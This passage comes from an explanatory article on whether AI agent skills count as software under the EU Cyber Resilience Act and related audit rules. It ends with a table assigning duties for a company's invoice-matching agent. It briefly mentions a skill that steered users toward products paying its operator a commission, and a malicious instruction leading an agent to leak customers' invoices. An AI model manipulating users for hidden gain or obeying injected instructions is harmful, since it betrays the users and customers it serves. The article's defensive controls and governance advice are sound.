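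It isn't clear that a skill's `SKILL.md` page is software under the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The script in the skill's folder plainly fits that definition. *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, by the law firm BCLP, reads the definition broadly, to include every piece of code that enables orders to be given to a computer. The instructions in a skill do give orders to a computer, through a language model. But calling ordinary English "code" stretches the word, even when a machine can follow it.

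For most skills the answer won't affect the author, because the Act doesn't cover someone who shares a skill without trying to earn money from it either way. A skill like money-radar, which steered users towards products that paid its operator a commission, looks more like a commercial activity. If it counted as software, its operator could be a manufacturer with legal duties, but an authority would first have to identify the operator.

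A company that sells an agent containing skills can't rely on this uncertainty. Even if `SKILL.md` isn't a component that requires due diligence, the agent as a whole must meet the Act's security requirements. The company would be responsible if a malicious instruction made the agent leak customers' invoices.

The status of skill marketplaces is also unsettled. A free index that only hosts skills would probably get the same exemption as PyPI. One that sold skills, or charged for top placement in its rankings, might count as a distributor. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees the skill format, but that doesn't make it responsible for the skills people write in it.

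It is also unclear whether the inventory rules cover skills. DORA's detailed rules refer to libraries and PCI DSS refers to software components, so an auditor could reasonably decide either way about a page of instructions. The department should list its skills anyway, because when nobody can identify a skill's author, only the company using it can take responsibility.

### Who does what for the invoice agent

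The colleague from IT already does most of the security work, so the department should name a deputy for her. Otherwise an urgent fix could wait until she returns from holiday. The analyst shouldn't approve her own skill. The finance manager needs to be responsible for the whole agent, because the manager can decide to stop it and return to matching by hand.

The maintainer's tasks in this table are reasonable requests, and the company can't enforce them without a contract.

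| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the agent should run, and keep a manual fallback | The finance manager | The department's payments depend on it |
| Keep the inventory of packages, skills and services | The colleague from IT | She can scan the server and the laptop |
| Write and maintain the invoice-matching skill | The analyst | She knows how the matching should work |
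| Review new components and changes | The colleague from IT | Someone other than the author should approve a skill |
| Install monthly updates and urgent fixes | The colleague from IT or her deputy | Nobody outside the company can do it |
| Limit what the agent can change in the ledger | The accounting system's administrator | The agent's own instructions can't enforce the limit |
| Confirm a supplier's new bank details by phone | A named person in accounts payable | The agent must not be the only source |
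| Release payments | A second person in finance | The person who prepared the batch might miss an error |
| Enforce the daily payment limit | The bank | Malware on the company's server can't change it |
| Secure the publishing account and announce any handover | The PDF package's maintainer | Nobody else can, and it takes little time |
| Report bugs in the PDF package, with a fix where possible | The analyst, with help from IT | She sees which invoices fail |
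| Block a malicious release | PyPI | It can stop the downloads for everyone |
| Isolate machines and replace stolen credentials | The colleague from IT or her deputy | They know which machines and accounts the agent uses |
| Report a data theft and warn the suppliers | The finance manager, with the company's privacy officer | The company has the legal duty |
| Set aside money for packages that would be hard to replace | The finance manager | The company benefits from the work |
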